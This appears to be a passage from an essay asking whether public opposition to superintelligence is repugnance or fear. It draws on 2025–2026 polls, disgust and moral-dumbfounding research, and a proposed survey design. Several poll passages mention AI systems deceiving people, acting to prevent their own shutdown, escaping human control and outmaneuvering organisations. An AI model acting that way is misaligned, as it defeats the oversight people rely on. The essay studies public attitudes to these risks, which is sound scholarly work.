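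The 64% consists of 30% who would never allow superhuman AI and 34% who would allow it once it was safe. Half of American adults would therefore accept it on some terms: that 34%, plus the 16% who would let companies go ahead. This doesn't count anyone from the group that Bryson Gillette called ambiguous. Because the 34% can be included in either total, a campaigner against superintelligence can accurately report that nearly two-thirds of the public oppose building it under present conditions, and an AI company can accurately report that at least half would accept it under the right ones.

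For the argument from repugnance, the 34% belong on the company's side. They may find superhuman AI repugnant, but they do not think creating a safe one would be wrong enough to forbid. Anyone who did think so should have chosen "never", so at most roughly 30% of American adults in October 2025 would have forbidden a safe superintelligence on principle. The true share could be much lower, since some of the 30% may only have doubted that superintelligence could ever be safe.

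Bryson Gillette asked the same question about expert-level AI, meaning autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled human professionals. Of the respondents, 17% said never and 40% would wait for proof of safety. Total opposition was only seven points higher for superhuman AI than for expert-level AI (64% versus 57%), but permanent opposition was thirteen points higher. This pattern is what one would expect if the idea of a superior mind repels people.

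But fear would also explain this result. A system that is better than any human at strategy is harder to control than one that matches a good professional, and the description of superhuman AI included the ability to "outmaneuver human organizations". Respondents also considered both kinds of AI in the same survey, which may have encouraged them to be stricter about the more capable kind.

### Polls on AI in general

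News organisations and universities ran many polls in the autumn of 2026, mostly about AI as a whole. YouGov questioned 2,051 adults for CBS News on September 16–18. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, most wanted AI development to slow down and very few wanted it to stop, although most also worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

A poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, found a similar pattern. The Los Angeles Times reported in October that 64% of respondents thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. (The 64% in the 2025 survey is a separate result.) About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Most of those who thought AI was developing too fast presumably still want it to develop, but more slowly.

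Support for safety measures is even higher. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, 73% of respondents were concerned about a threat to human survival and 86% backed independent safety standards for AI companies. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 86% of likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. These people may still prefer that such systems did not exist, but an off switch is needed only if the systems are built, so large majorities for safety measures don't show that a large majority opposes building them.

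Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, noted that Americans in the results were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about a future AI threatening humanity. Their chief worry, then, is about human criminals and governments, and would arise with any powerful tool.

*Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, from The Pulse of NH, reports an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos that asked about particular risks. Large majorities saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers (73%), eliminating many jobs (65%) and leaving people unable to make their own decisions without it (62%). The last of these comes closest to the third premise of the reconstruction, that human judgement would no longer settle how humans live. But respondents could also have been thinking of everyday dependence, such as a teenager who can't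 choose a film without asking a chatbot. The same poll found that 57% thought AI bad for society, while 50% thought it good for them personally.

Kass cited the range of people repelled by cloning as support for his argument, and opponents of superhuman AI are also a varied group. In the 2025 survey they were older and somewhat more often female than the population, but Bryson Gillette found them ideologically similar to adults overall. A year later, the parties differed more sharply in their attitudes to AI in general. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), which reports a September poll by Public First for Politico, says that 17% of the left and 17% of the right thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, but 58% of the left wanted to pause AI development, compared with 44% of the right. In the ABC poll, 63% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans called AI bad for society. These gaps may mean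 that partisanship has begun to shape the answers, or only that people who share a fear disagree about what the government should do.

Evidence from other countries is more limited. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) reports an online poll of 1,800 adults in Russia, conducted November 3–6, 2026. Asked about fears that AI could escape human control, 18% said they were definitely well founded, 41% said probably, and 31% thought them exaggerated. Among those over 60, 68% took these fears seriously, compared with 49% of those under 30. In the United States, younger people are more negative about AI than older people. The American and Russian questions differ, so the contrast proves little, but it is a reason not to assume that American opinion is universal. The Russian question was also about danger, and someone can think AI is likely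 to escape control without finding it repugnant.

### How definitions and sponsors change the answer

The size of a majority depends heavily on what pollsters ask, as polls on human extinction show. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% of registered voters thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct. In the ABC poll, 33% saw a high risk of extinction. Politico's own summary, quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, was that 63% think AI could destroy humanity one day, but that total includes 26% who saw only a moderate risk. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% were "concerned", but people can be concerned about something they consider very unlikely. All four polls date from between late May and October 2026, and an advocate could cite whichever figure suited her case.

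A definition of superintelligence can also include the objection to it, as the Sanders and Casar bill does by making resistance to shutdown part of the definition. Sanders's office described the bill's aim as stopping "AI oligarchs" from building machines that humans cannot control. Bryson Gillette's 2025 description was more balanced, presenting benefits as well as risks. Between 53% and 67% of respondents rated each of six benefits of superhuman AI a good reason to develop it.

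Most polls that name superintelligence come from organisations with an interest in the result. The Future of Life Institute and the AI Policy Institute both want tighter limits on AI, and Data for Progress is a progressive firm that tested support for a progressive senator's bill. Their polls report higher support for a pause than Politico's, which found 48% in favour, 31% against and 22% unsure. The Future of Life Institute found 64% in favour of an immediate pause until developers had proved advanced AI safe, and Data for Progress found 68% in favour of a combined pause and ban.

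Sponsorship may not explain the difference. Data for Progress recorded only about 7% who neither supported nor opposed the bill, so its respondents either had fewer ways to avoid the question or were less inclined to. If we leave out the undecided in both polls, support rises to 61% in Politico's and 73% in Data for Progress's, and the gap shrinks from twenty points to twelve. Likely voters may also differ from adults in general, and a pause that lasts until AI is safe is easier to accept than one without an obvious end. A pollster with no position on AI would have to repeat an advocate's question word for word to isolate the sponsor's influence.

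### Opinions formed on the spot

Many people have no settled view of superintelligence before a pollster describes it to them. The Future of Life Institute reported that 49% of its respondents expected superhuman AI within five years. Six months later, YouGov (2026) asked how AI would compare with human professionals in ten years. Only 28% expected it to be better at scientific research, and 13% at complex ethical decisions. Half of the public can't really expect AI to surpass humans at virtually everything in five years if so few expect it to be better at science in ten. The Future of Life Institute's respondents had just read that many researchers thought superhuman AI might follow expert-level AI within months or weeks, and some of them probably based their forecast on that description.

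The 2025 survey contains other signs that respondents answered hastily. For each of six risks, ranging from human extinction to a transformation of society and values, between 61% and 66% of respondents rated it a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. People who had thought about the risks separately would be unlikely to find them all about equally persuasive, so many respondents probably answered all six questions according to their general attitude to AI. Also, 23% rated possible human extinction a bad reason not to develop superhuman AI. Some of them may have thought extinction too improbable to matter, but others must have been confused by the negatives in the question.

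People who know AI well can be uneasy about it too. Among respondents who worked in AI or machine learning, 52% supported unrestricted development of advanced AI, but slow, heavily regulated development had the most support of any approach, so some must have supported both.

Still, the opposition doesn't seem to come from ignorance. Bryson Gillette tested respondents on what AI can already do, and 72% of high scorers opposed superhuman AI or wanted it delayed until proven safe, compared with 49% of low scorers. But the test gave credit for knowing that AI systems can deceive people and act to prevent their own shutdown, so people who follow alarming news about AI would do well on it. Opponents were also more likely than other adults to describe their own knowledge as basic or non-existent.

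Sincere opinions can still be shallow. In Jain's poll of 3,008 registered voters, only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues, and almost none of those who thought extinction likely did so. Perhaps they expected extinction to come long after the next election, or thought that politicians could do nothing about it. But Kass described a horror that people cannot set aside, and these voters seem to set theirs aside quite easily. Many of their answers would fail Rawls's test for considered judgements.

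### Unease and the news

Some of the autumn polls came soon after alarming events. Widely reported AI security incidents had occurred over the summer, and Public First polled for Politico on September 13–15, just as current and former employees of the AI company Anthropic were warning that AI could kill everyone and the company's chief executive was calling for a slowdown. Ron Theusch, the truck driver, mentioned an older influence to the Los Angeles Times, saying that "people relate to" *The Terminator*, in which robots come back and kill people.

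However, American opinion of AI had been worsening for some time before the summer. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports a Quinnipiac poll from March 2026 in which 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up eleven points from April 2025. The share who expected AI to reduce job opportunities had risen fourteen points, to 70%. The summer's incidents cannot have caused either increase.

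How much the incidents added is harder to measure. The Future of Life Institute cites a March 2025 YouGov poll in which 37% of respondents were concerned that AI could end the human race. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival. The two firms asked different questions, so the change in wording may account for much of the apparent doubling. Repeating the Future of Life Institute's 2025 question now, and again after a quiet year, would show whether permanent opposition had grown and whether the increase lasted.

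The timing also helps show what kind of unease people feel. When a system breaks into a company's network, everyone has a new reason to think that AI is dangerous, but not that creating a safe superintelligence would be wrong. So if opposition jumps after an incident and then subsides, most of the jump was probably fear. Some people, however, might think about superior minds for the first time because of the news and discover an objection unrelated to the incident. They would probably still hold that objection after the news coverage ended.

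### Asking about wrongness and revulsion

None of the polls above measured whether people think creating a superintelligence would be wrong in itself. The closest is an October 2025 University of Wisconsin–Madison survey of 2,519 US adults, which covered AI in general. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 26.5% agreed that "regardless of the potential benefits, it is wrong to create artificial intelligence", 49.5% disagreed and 24% did neither. Only 7.1% agreed strongly.

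The statement comes close to testing for consequence-insensitive opposition, meaning opposition that people say they would keep however large the benefits and however small the risks. But it sets aside only the benefits. A woman who opposed AI only because she was certain it would kill her children could fully agree with the statement, yet she would drop her opposition if she became convinced that AI was harmless.

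There are reasons to doubt that all of the 26.5% meant what they agreed to. The survey's description of AI included photo applications that recognise faces and services that recommend films, and it is hard to believe that a quarter of Americans think it wrong to create a film recommendation service whatever its benefits. They were presumably picturing something grander. Moreover, only 24.2% agreed that creating AI is "a matter of right and wrong" at all. At least a few respondents therefore called it wrong without agreeing that it was a moral question. (Perhaps they took "a matter of right and wrong" to mean that the issue was simple.)

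Other answers in the same survey are closer to Kass's view. Eom and colleagues found that 59.4% expected the use of AI in science and technology to cross boundaries that should never be crossed, and 64.4% expected it to make it too difficult to say what is human and what is not. Each majority is more than twice the share who called it wrong to create AI. Many people evidently expect AI to cross such boundaries without thinking that nobody should have made it, much as they might expect cars to cause deaths. The format may also have inflated the numbers, since people tend to agree with a pollster's statements. In this survey, 65.9% also agreed that AI would allow humanity to push beyond its current limits.

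Pollsters have paid even less attention to revulsion. In the spring of 2026, YouGov asked people to choose any number of words from a list to describe how they felt about advances in AI. "Cautious" came first with 54%, followed by "concerned" with 47% and "skeptical" with 38%, while 23% chose "scared". The list did not include "disgusted", "repelled" or anything similar. Only 2% answered "none of the above", but that doesn't show that revulsion is rare, because someone who felt it could have chosen "concerned".

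The Institute for Family Studies (2026), a conservative-leaning research group, asked voters to choose among four descriptions of AI. It found that 36% saw AI as "a big threat" and 35% as "concerning". It also warned that many Americans hate AI with a "visceral passion" that is hard to capture with multiple-choice answers. That may be true, but people canviscerally hate AI because it threatens their wages, and the survey provides no way to distinguish that hatred from repugnance.

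The reconstruction's second premise is therefore untested. A pollster could test it by asking people to suppose that engineers had proved that a superintelligence would stay under human control and harm nobody. The pollster would then ask whether creating it would still be wrong and, separately, whether the idea still repelled them. The questions need to be separate because people can be repelled by something they think is permissible, as many are by eating insects. The pollster should also ask whether respondents believed the proof, because anyone who did not would still be answering a question about danger.

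## Telling repugnance from fear

A person who fears superintelligence expects it to escape control, take her job or kill her family, so good evidence that it won't ought to calm her. Repugnance at the project itself involves no such prediction, so the same evidence gives a person no reason to feel it less. If opponents are only afraid, the argument from repugnance loses its second premise.

Repugnance and fear are hard to tell apart in practice. Fear can outlast the evidence that should end it, as when a nervous flyer knows the accident statistics but is still afraid. People also tend to believe bad things about what repels them, much as voters who loathe a politician readily believe that he takes bribes, so people who find a technology repugnant may tell a pollster that it is very risky. Psychologists ran into both problems during a long dispute about genetically modified (GM) food.

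### Absolute opposition to GM food

GM food is a good test case because experts and the public disagreed widely about its safety. In a 2015 Pew survey, 88% of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science thought it was safe to eat, compared with 37% of the public. Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016), in *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, suspected that many opponents were not weighing risks at all.

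In 2013, researchers surveyed a sample of Americans that matched the population in age, gender and income, and kept the 859 people who passed two attention checks. Respondents said whether they opposed genetically engineering plants and animals, and whether it should be "prohibited no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks". The researchers dropped 56 people whose two answers contradicted each other. Of the rest, 64% were opposed, and 71% of those opponents wanted it prohibited regardless of the benefits and risks. This second group made up 46% of the sample.

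Respondents also read short scenes in which someone eats modified tomatoes, apples, tuna or milk, and rated their disgust and anger from 1 to 9. Consequence-insensitive opponents averaged 5.5 for disgust, other opponents 4.4 and supporters 2.6. When the researchers put both emotions into one statistical model, only disgust distinguished consequence-insensitive opponents from other opponents. For fishing that kills dolphins, which 72% of respondents opposed absolutely, anger distinguished the two groups. Consequence-insensitive opponents of GM food were also more easily disgusted in general.

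So far this looks like what Kass described, a revulsion that takes no account of consequences. But Scott and colleagues also asked how much people supported legal restrictions on GM food, and perceived risk predicted that support much more strongly than disgust did, with a standardised coefficient of 0.55 against 0.12. (The coefficient is the change in support, in standard deviations, when one factor rises by a standard deviation and the others stay the same.) The researchers replied that disgust probably makes people see more risk. Including this indirect effect raised the total effect of disgust to 0.34. However, this calculation assumes that disgust comes before the perception of risk, which a survey taken at a single time can't show.

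### The case for perceived harm

Gray and Schein (2016), in *No Absolutism Here*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that the absolutism was not real. Among the people who had said that no benefit would change their minds, perceived risk predicted support for restrictions with a coefficient of 0.56, while the coefficient for disgust was 0.08, which was not distinguishable from zero. Gray and Schein say that harm explained over thirty times as much of the variation as disgust did. They seem to have reached that ratio by squaring the coefficients, whose unsquared ratio is seven.

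Seven is still a lot. Among opponents who supposedly didn't care about consequences, support for restrictions rose with the risk they perceived, somewhat more steeply than among other opponents. If they really didn't care about consequences, their support shouldn't have depended on the risk.

People may call for a ban no matter what because they can't imagine the practice without its harms. Gray and Schein ask whether child prostitution should be banned however great its benefits. Nearly everyone says yes because it harms children, and nobody can take seriously a world in which it does good. Similarly, someone who believes that GM food causes cancer may be unable to imagine a harmless version, so her answer is still about food she thinks is harmful.

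This is a strong objection to using the 71% as a measure of repugnance. Many opponents of superintelligence would find it just as hard to imagine a safe one. But Gray and Schein have not shown that harm is all the opponents care about. Someone who already hates an idea may rate every risk on the list as high, and someone can believe that a practice is both harmful and wrong in itself. Gray and Schein also concede that disgust best predicted which opponents called themselves immovable. Perceived risk was associated with how much legal restriction people wanted.

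### What people mean by "disgusting"

Psychologists usually connect disgust with reactions such as nausea, gagging and loss of appetite, but in ordinary speech people also say they are disgusted by things like a parking fine. Scott and colleagues may have run into this problem. In three of their four scenes, people reported more disgust when the eater did not know that the food was modified. Not knowing that a tomato is modified does not make it more contaminating, and the researchers guessed that respondents were reacting to the seller's deception.

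Royzman, Cusimano and Leeman (2017), in *What lies beneath?*, tried to identify the feeling involved. They gave 130 students at the University of Pennsylvania seven unpleasant scenes, including mould on leftovers, a cockroach running across the floor and a handshake with a sweaty stranger. In one session the students rated how "disgusting" each scene was. In another, three weeks before or after, they rated twelve specific reactions, such as gagging, feeling "creeped out" and wanting to tell someone off. Three weeks after the second session, in a survey that seemed unrelated, they rated how far they agreed with restricting GM food, nuclear power and stem cell research regardless of benefits and risks.

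The table gives the correlations with that last set of answers, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

| What the students reported | Absolute opposition to GM food | Absolute opposition to all three technologies |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes are "disgusting" | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Nausea, gagging, lost appetite | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| Feeling creeped out | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Valuing purity | 0.35 | 0.46 |

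Students who were easily creeped out were more opposed to GM food, but students who gagged easily were not. When Royzman and colleagues asked 42 of the students what "creeped out" meant, they mostly associated it with nervousness about a possible threat, such as an oddly dressed man who watches them from the shadows but has done nothing so far. This suggests that much of what looked like disgust at new technology is wariness about dangers that nobody can yet specify. The evidence is modest, though, because the correlation with opposition was 0.25, which accounts for about 6% of the variation, and the sample was one group of students.

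The paper gives less attention to the purity score, in the bottom row of the table, but that score matters more for Kass's argument. It comes from a questionnaire about moral values, which asks, among other things, whether acts can be wrong because they are unnatural. It predicted absolute opposition better than any of the feelings did. Some of that advantage is probably artificial, because the students answered the purity and technology questions together, weeks after reporting their feelings. Even so, repugnance does not require nausea, and people who oppose a technology without feeling sick may still be convinced that it crosses a moral line.

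The same point limits what we can conclude from *Measurement is the core disgust problem* (Cusimano, Royzman and colleagues, 2018), a reply to a critique by Inbar and Scott. The researchers asked 922 people online what they felt while thinking about genetically engineering plants and animals for food. Of those who had to choose between "angry" and "disgusted", 62% chose "disgusted". Of those given twelve options, only 2.8% chose "grossed out". The rest wrote freely, as if in a diary. Only 1.7% of them used a word for disgust, and about one in seven mentioned any emotion.

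Among consequence-insensitive opponents, 73% reported disgust when given two options, 7% when given twelve, and 4% when writing freely. Those given twelve options most often chose "suspicious" (27%) or "worried" (22%). Of those who wrote freely, 60% wrote only about harm and risk.

Some of this collapse must come from the change of word. Someone appalled by how a seed company has treated farmers might say she is disgusted but is unlikely to say she is grossed out, and none of the twelve options described moral revulsion. Still, when a survey offers only two emotions, its finding that most people felt one of them is unreliable.

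Inbar and Scott had objected that nausea is incidental to disgust as scientists now understand it, and that nausea suits scenes about eating better than scenes about sores and sweat. Cusimano and colleagues replied by quoting many disgust researchers, including Scott's co-author Rozin, who tie the emotion to the mouth. They also said their claim is that people who are alert to uncertain threats are more likely to oppose GM food, and denied having claimed that fear is the main thing people feel about it. This claim is narrower than "fear, not disgust" and fits their results better.

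### Whether opponents mean what they say

Large majorities for "no matter what" appear in more than one survey. Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2025), in *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*, put the question to nationally representative samples totaling 1,599 people in three countries. Among opponents, 81% in the United States, 87% in Germany and 93% in France were consequence-insensitive. These people were also less willing to eat the food than other opponents and more willing to campaign against it. That suggests conviction, but someone who thought the food was poisonous would also have reason to do both.

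Trying to change opponents' minds is more informative. In a pilot study, Scott and colleagues gave 355 online workers ten arguments for GM food, including its potential to prevent blindness among poor people who lack vitamin A. Of those who read the arguments before answering the questions about absolute opposition, 29% were absolutely opposed, compared with 35% of those who answered the questions first. The gap could easily be chance, but the pilot was too small to rule out a real shift of several points. Jonathan Baron and a colleague had found in 2000 that people will set aside a supposedly absolute value if someone offers them a strong enough argument. Scott and colleagues could not explain why their result was different.

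The available answers may also matter. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey let opponents of superhuman AI say they would accept it once it was safe, and about half of them did. Respondents in the GM food surveys could only accept or reject a sentence about hypothetical benefits. The technologies differ, so the comparison is loose, but some of the people who called for a ban regardless would probably have chosen a middle option if they had been given one.

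### Moral opposition to AI

Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, including Inbar, applied the same approach to AI in a preprint, *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*. They first analysed the moral language in 69,890 American news headlines from 2018 to 2024. Headlines about AI used about as much moral language as those about GM organisms and vaccines, and the sharpest rise came within weeks of ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. This analysis measures how journalists write, and readers may not share their tone.

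The researchers then surveyed representative samples of Americans about uses of AI such as art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. Only a minority opposed each use outright, ranging from 6% to 44%. Most of these opponents said that no balance of risks and benefits would change their view. They also tended to say that the use was wrong regardless of how much of it occurred, and would be wrong even in a country where everyone accepted it. An earlier version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reported that most opponents disregarded risks and benefits for only three of the four applications (art, companionship and legal AI).

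People who condemned one application, such as AI art, were also likely to condemn others, such as AI lawyers, and a statistical model with a single underlying factor fit the answers best. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues interpret this factor as a general moral sentiment about AI rather than separate judgements about what each product might do. They add that the opponents with the strongest moral views usually defended them in practical terms, which they take as a sign that the practical reasons came after the moral views.

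Both findings have another explanation. Royzman and colleagues also found a single factor behind opposition to GM food, nuclear power and stem cells, and it was related to how easily people were creeped out. A general distrust of technology companies could produce a single factor too. Gray and Schein would explain the practical language by saying that people talk about harm because they see harm. To choose between these accounts, a researcher would have to remove the harm and find out whether the opposition remained.

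The most impressive part of the preprint is a test of behaviour, for which the researchers invited earlier participants back, some after 75 days and others after 573, to do a task in which using AI would benefit them. An increase of one standard deviation in the earlier moralization score was associated with a 42% drop in their use of AI. People who give up a benefit more than a year after stating an objection probably meant it. But the test measured use of AI, and many people who wouldn't use a product have no view on whether anyone should have invented it. Turning down a benefit in an experiment also doesn't show that someone would turn down a cure for her child's leukaemia, which is closer to what "no matter how great the benefits" implies.

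It is uncertain how far any of this applies to superintelligence. People who condemn AI art absolutely are unlikely to do so because they fear it is dangerous, though they may be worried about illustrators' wages. With superintelligence, danger is the first thing many people think of, so fear could account for much more of the opposition. The preprint makes it plausible that some Americans object morally to AI in general. Those people would presumably object to superintelligence too, but they may be a small part of the majority who tell pollsters they oppose building it.

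### Smarter machines, feeling machines and uploaded minds

If people are repelled by a mind superior to their own, their repugnance should grow as a machine becomes more intelligent, even if it becomes no more dangerous. Experimenters can vary the machine's intelligence by changing what participants read about it. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett start from the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a more intelligent system need not be more moral. They contrast it with the unspoken assumption that better performance makes a system safer.

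One of their passages tells participants that AI will probably become far more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and that this "may happen far sooner than we think". A study of repugnance could well start from a passage like this, but would need to change it. The claim about timing could alarm people by itself, since a rapid change leaves less time to prepare. And a reader who assumes that smarter machines are safer would become less afraid as the machine's intelligence rose, which could hide any increase in repugnance. An experimenter would therefore have to state the machine's intelligence and safety separately, and vary one at a time.

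A machine's capacity to feel may disturb people more than its intelligence does. In *Feeling Robots and Human Zombies* (2012), Schein's co-author Kurt Gray and the psychologist Daniel Wegner told some participants that a supercomputer could feel hunger, fear and other emotions, and told others that it could plan and act for itself. The computer that could feel unnerved people more. If the same is true of superintelligence, part of the public's unease may be about artificial feelings and would apply equally to a sentient machine of low intelligence. That would fit the Sentience Institute's finding that slightly more Americans would ban sentient AI than AI smarter than humans. But Gray and Wegner measured how uneasy people felt and did not ask whether building the computer was wrong.

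Michael Laakasuo and colleagues studied condemnation of transferring a person's mind to a computer in *What Makes People Approve or Condemn Mind Upload Technology?* (2018). Participants who cared more about purity, and those more sensitive to sexual disgust, condemned it more strongly, while those who knew more science fiction were more approving. The link with sexual disgust is curious because uploading isn't sexual. Some people may have a general aversion to violations of the natural order, which questions about sexual disgust also detect.

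This is the closest existing evidence that something like disgust affects people's judgements about artificial minds. Royzman's criticism applies here, though, because a scale that asks how "disgusting" things are may pick up other kinds of dislike. Uploading also usually means abandoning a human body, which creating a superintelligence does not, so people who recoil from uploading may not recoil from superintelligence. The effect of science fiction is ambiguous too, because familiarity may reduce repugnance, as Caplan would expect, or people who find such ideas repellent may avoid science fiction.

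### Survey questions for superintelligence

The GM food questions can be adapted to superintelligence only if their wording about risk also changes. Scott and colleagues asked about a ban however "minor" the risks. A minor risk of human extinction is much harder to accept than a minor risk of a bad harvest, so someone whose only objection is fear could reasonably agree to ban superintelligence on those terms. The question should say that there is no risk.

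Two other questions from the GM food surveys would also mislead if used about superintelligence. The first is whether allowing some of a practice is as wrong as allowing twice as much. For crops, a yes suggests an objection on principle, but someone who thinks a single superintelligence could kill everyone has a purely practical reason to say yes. The second is whether the practice would be wrong in a country where everyone accepted it. A frightened person would also say yes to this, because a superintelligence built in that country could harm people elsewhere.

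*Repugnance and consequence-insensitivity* (2025), a blog post about the three-country study, quotes a newer statement in which respondents say whether they are "offended by the idea of putting a monetary price on allowing this". Their answers would help tell repugnance from fear only if they already believed that the system was safe, since people also take offence at being offered money to gamble with their children's lives.

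A better survey would put its questions in roughly this order:

1. *What goes through your mind when you think about companies building a superintelligence?* Respondents write freely, before the survey has suggested any emotion to them. Readers who don't know their other answers then record whether they mention harm, wrongness, both or neither.
2. *How strongly do you feel each of the following?* The list includes worried, suspicious, creeped out, sick to the stomach, morally repelled, hopeful and nothing in particular, and respondents rate every item.
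3. *Should the law prohibit building it?* A random half of respondents answer this as it stands. The other half first read that years of independent testing have shown that the system would stay under human control, harm nobody and put nobody out of work.
4. *How likely is it that this system would do serious harm anyway?* Only the second half answer this.
5. *Would building it still be wrong, and if so, what would be wrong with it?* The second half answer this too, in their own words.

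The third question is an experiment, so it doesn't depend on people knowing their own motives. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of the first half want a prohibition but only 25% of the second half do. Assurances of safety would then have removed more than half of the opposition. The remaining 25% would still include people who didn't believe the assurances, and the fourth question would help identify them. Repeating the experiment with a system that only matches a skilled professional would show whether the remaining opposition has anything to do with superiority. The researchers should also collect the ratings of feelings in a separate session some weeks earlier, as Royzman and colleagues did, so that respondents don't adjust one set of answers to match the other.

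| Answers from someone who believes the system is safe | Likeliest interpretation |
|---|---|
| No longer wants a ban; had felt worried or creeped out | Fear of harm |
| Still wants a ban; feels morally repelled; says the project is wrong | Repugnance |
| Thinks it permissible; still feels repelled | An aversion that the person does not endorse |
| Still thinks it wrong; reports no particular feeling | A moral judgement without repugnance |

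The group in the last row may be large. When Cusimano and colleagues let people write freely about GM food, 83% of its opponents mentioned no emotion. A respondent who calmly says that people ought to run their own affairs, and that a superintelligence would end this, has a moral intuition that deserves consideration. But she is not shuddering, so her answer would not support Kass's claim that the shudder itself contains wisdom.

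## Testing whether gut reactions carry moral information

Some opponents of superintelligence might still call creating it wrong even if they were sure it was safe. Their verdict is evidence only if people are more likely to react that way to wrong acts than to permissible ones. Nobody can check this directly for a disputed act, because people disagree about whether it is wrong. But psychologists can find out what makes a reaction appear, grow or fade, and a verdict that changed with the smell of the room, for example, would deserve little trust.

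### Intuition first, reasons afterwards

In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, Haidt (2001) argued that a moral judgement usually begins as a quick intuition, and that people reason afterwards, mostly to persuade others. He compared people to a lawyer building a case, whereas earlier psychologists had compared them to a judge looking for the truth. His best-known evidence is the story of the brother and sister, Julie and Mark. He called people "morally dumbfounded" when they kept condemning the pair after running out of reasons. *Moral Dumbfounding*, an online guide to the research, describes the original interviews as unpublished. In those interviews, 20% of participants said at first that the siblings had done nothing wrong. This rose to 32% after an interviewer rebutted the others' reasons, so about two-thirds still condemned the siblings.

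In a 1993 study, Haidt and two colleagues asked Americans and Brazilians about acts such as eating a dead pet dog or cleaning a toilet with the national flag. Most participants said nobody was hurt, yet they usually called the acts wrong. How much they would be bothered by watching an act predicted their verdicts better than their beliefs about whether it caused harm.

None of this shows that the intuitions are true, since people can argue just as hard for a false intuition as for a true one. Haidt was describing how people judge, not how they ought to, and he cited evidence that following moral intuitions on public policy often leads to poor or even disastrous results.

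A judgement isn't false just because the person making it can't explain it. May (2016), in *Repugnance as Performance Error*, gives the linguist Noam Chomsky's example "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". English speakers can tell that the sentence is grammatical, though few could say why. This gives Kass some support, but linguists later worked out the rules that speakers were following and tested them on new sentences, and nobody has done the same for the wisdom in repugnance.

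### Whether people really lack reasons

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, argued that Haidt's participants had good reasons, because they did not believe the story. The researchers gave the story to 24 students and asked how believable its assurances were. The students largely accepted that the siblings would keep their secret, but tended not to believe that the night would be harmless.

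When someone doubts that an act was harmless, an interviewer who replies that no harm was done gives her no reason to believe it and only makes it awkward for her to keep disagreeing. People also find it hard to reason as if something they believe were false. In a 1980 experiment, researchers gave people fictitious cases suggesting that risk-takers made either better or worse firefighters, then completely discredited the evidence. Most of its effect on their beliefs remained.

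Other participants may have thought that sex between siblings is wrong even if it hurts no one, much as many people think it is wrong to break a promise to a friend who has died. That is also a reason, but the interviewers counted only reasons based on harm. Royzman and colleagues estimated that the rate of dumbfounding was about zero once they accounted for participants' beliefs about harm and their moral principles. They also found that they could steer participants into appearing dumbfounded, and that the participants later took back what they had said.

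The true rate of dumbfounding may be above zero. "It is wrong to sleep with a relative" counts as a principle, but it nearly repeats the verdict. Some evidence also suggests that people become dumbfounded more often when they have to keep something else in mind, which would be odd if dumbfounding did not exist. Even so, Royzman and colleagues have made the siblings a poor example for Kass, who needs a conviction that remains after a person's reasons have failed. If people condemn the siblings because they expect sex between siblings to damage a family, anybody can state and check that belief. The siblings are also a poor example for Singer, who used them to show that people's reasons never produced their conviction.

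### Hypnosis, bad smells and bitter drinks

Haidt's interviewers asked people how much an act bothered them, but did not measure or induce disgust. This matters because people often feel disgusted by an act after judging it wrong. As May points out, disgust that follows a judgement is no evidence for it.

To separate the two, experimenters produce disgust by unrelated means and then ask for a moral judgement. In 2005, Thalia Wheatley and Haidt hypnotised people to feel a pang of disgust on reading an ordinary word, either "take" or "often". Participants rated misdeeds as more immoral when the description contained the word they had been hypnotised to respond to. In one story, a student representative merely chose discussion topics, and the disgust raised the average rating of his conduct from 2.7 to 14 on a 100-point scale of wrongness.

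Simone Schnall, Haidt and colleagues tried cruder methods in 2008. Some participants sat in a room that smelled of fart spray, while others worked at a filthy desk, recalled something disgusting or watched a scene from the film *Trainspotting* in which an addict searches a foul toilet for drugs. These participants judged various offences more harshly than control participants did. With every method except the spray, the effect appeared only among people who pay close attention to their bodily sensations.

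Some philosophers drew large conclusions from these studies. Jesse Prinz held that people can come to believe an act is wrong simply by having a negative emotion about it. But several other laboratories failed to find the effect, and Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, combined every experiment they could obtain. The table gives the average difference between disgusted participants and the rest in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely individual ratings vary. (The gap in average height between men and women is well over 1 on this scale.)

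| Experiments | Number | Extra harshness due to disgust |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50 | 0.11 |
| Published | 31 | 0.17 |
| Unpublished | 19 | 0.03 |
| Published, after correction for missing studies | 31, plus 10 estimated | −0.01 |

The correction is needed because journals tend to publish striking results. Results from small experiments vary widely, so some should overestimate the true effect and others should underestimate it. The small published studies mostly overestimated it, which suggests that researchers had not published the disappointing ones. The effect vanished once the analysis included statistical estimates of what the ten missing studies would have found.

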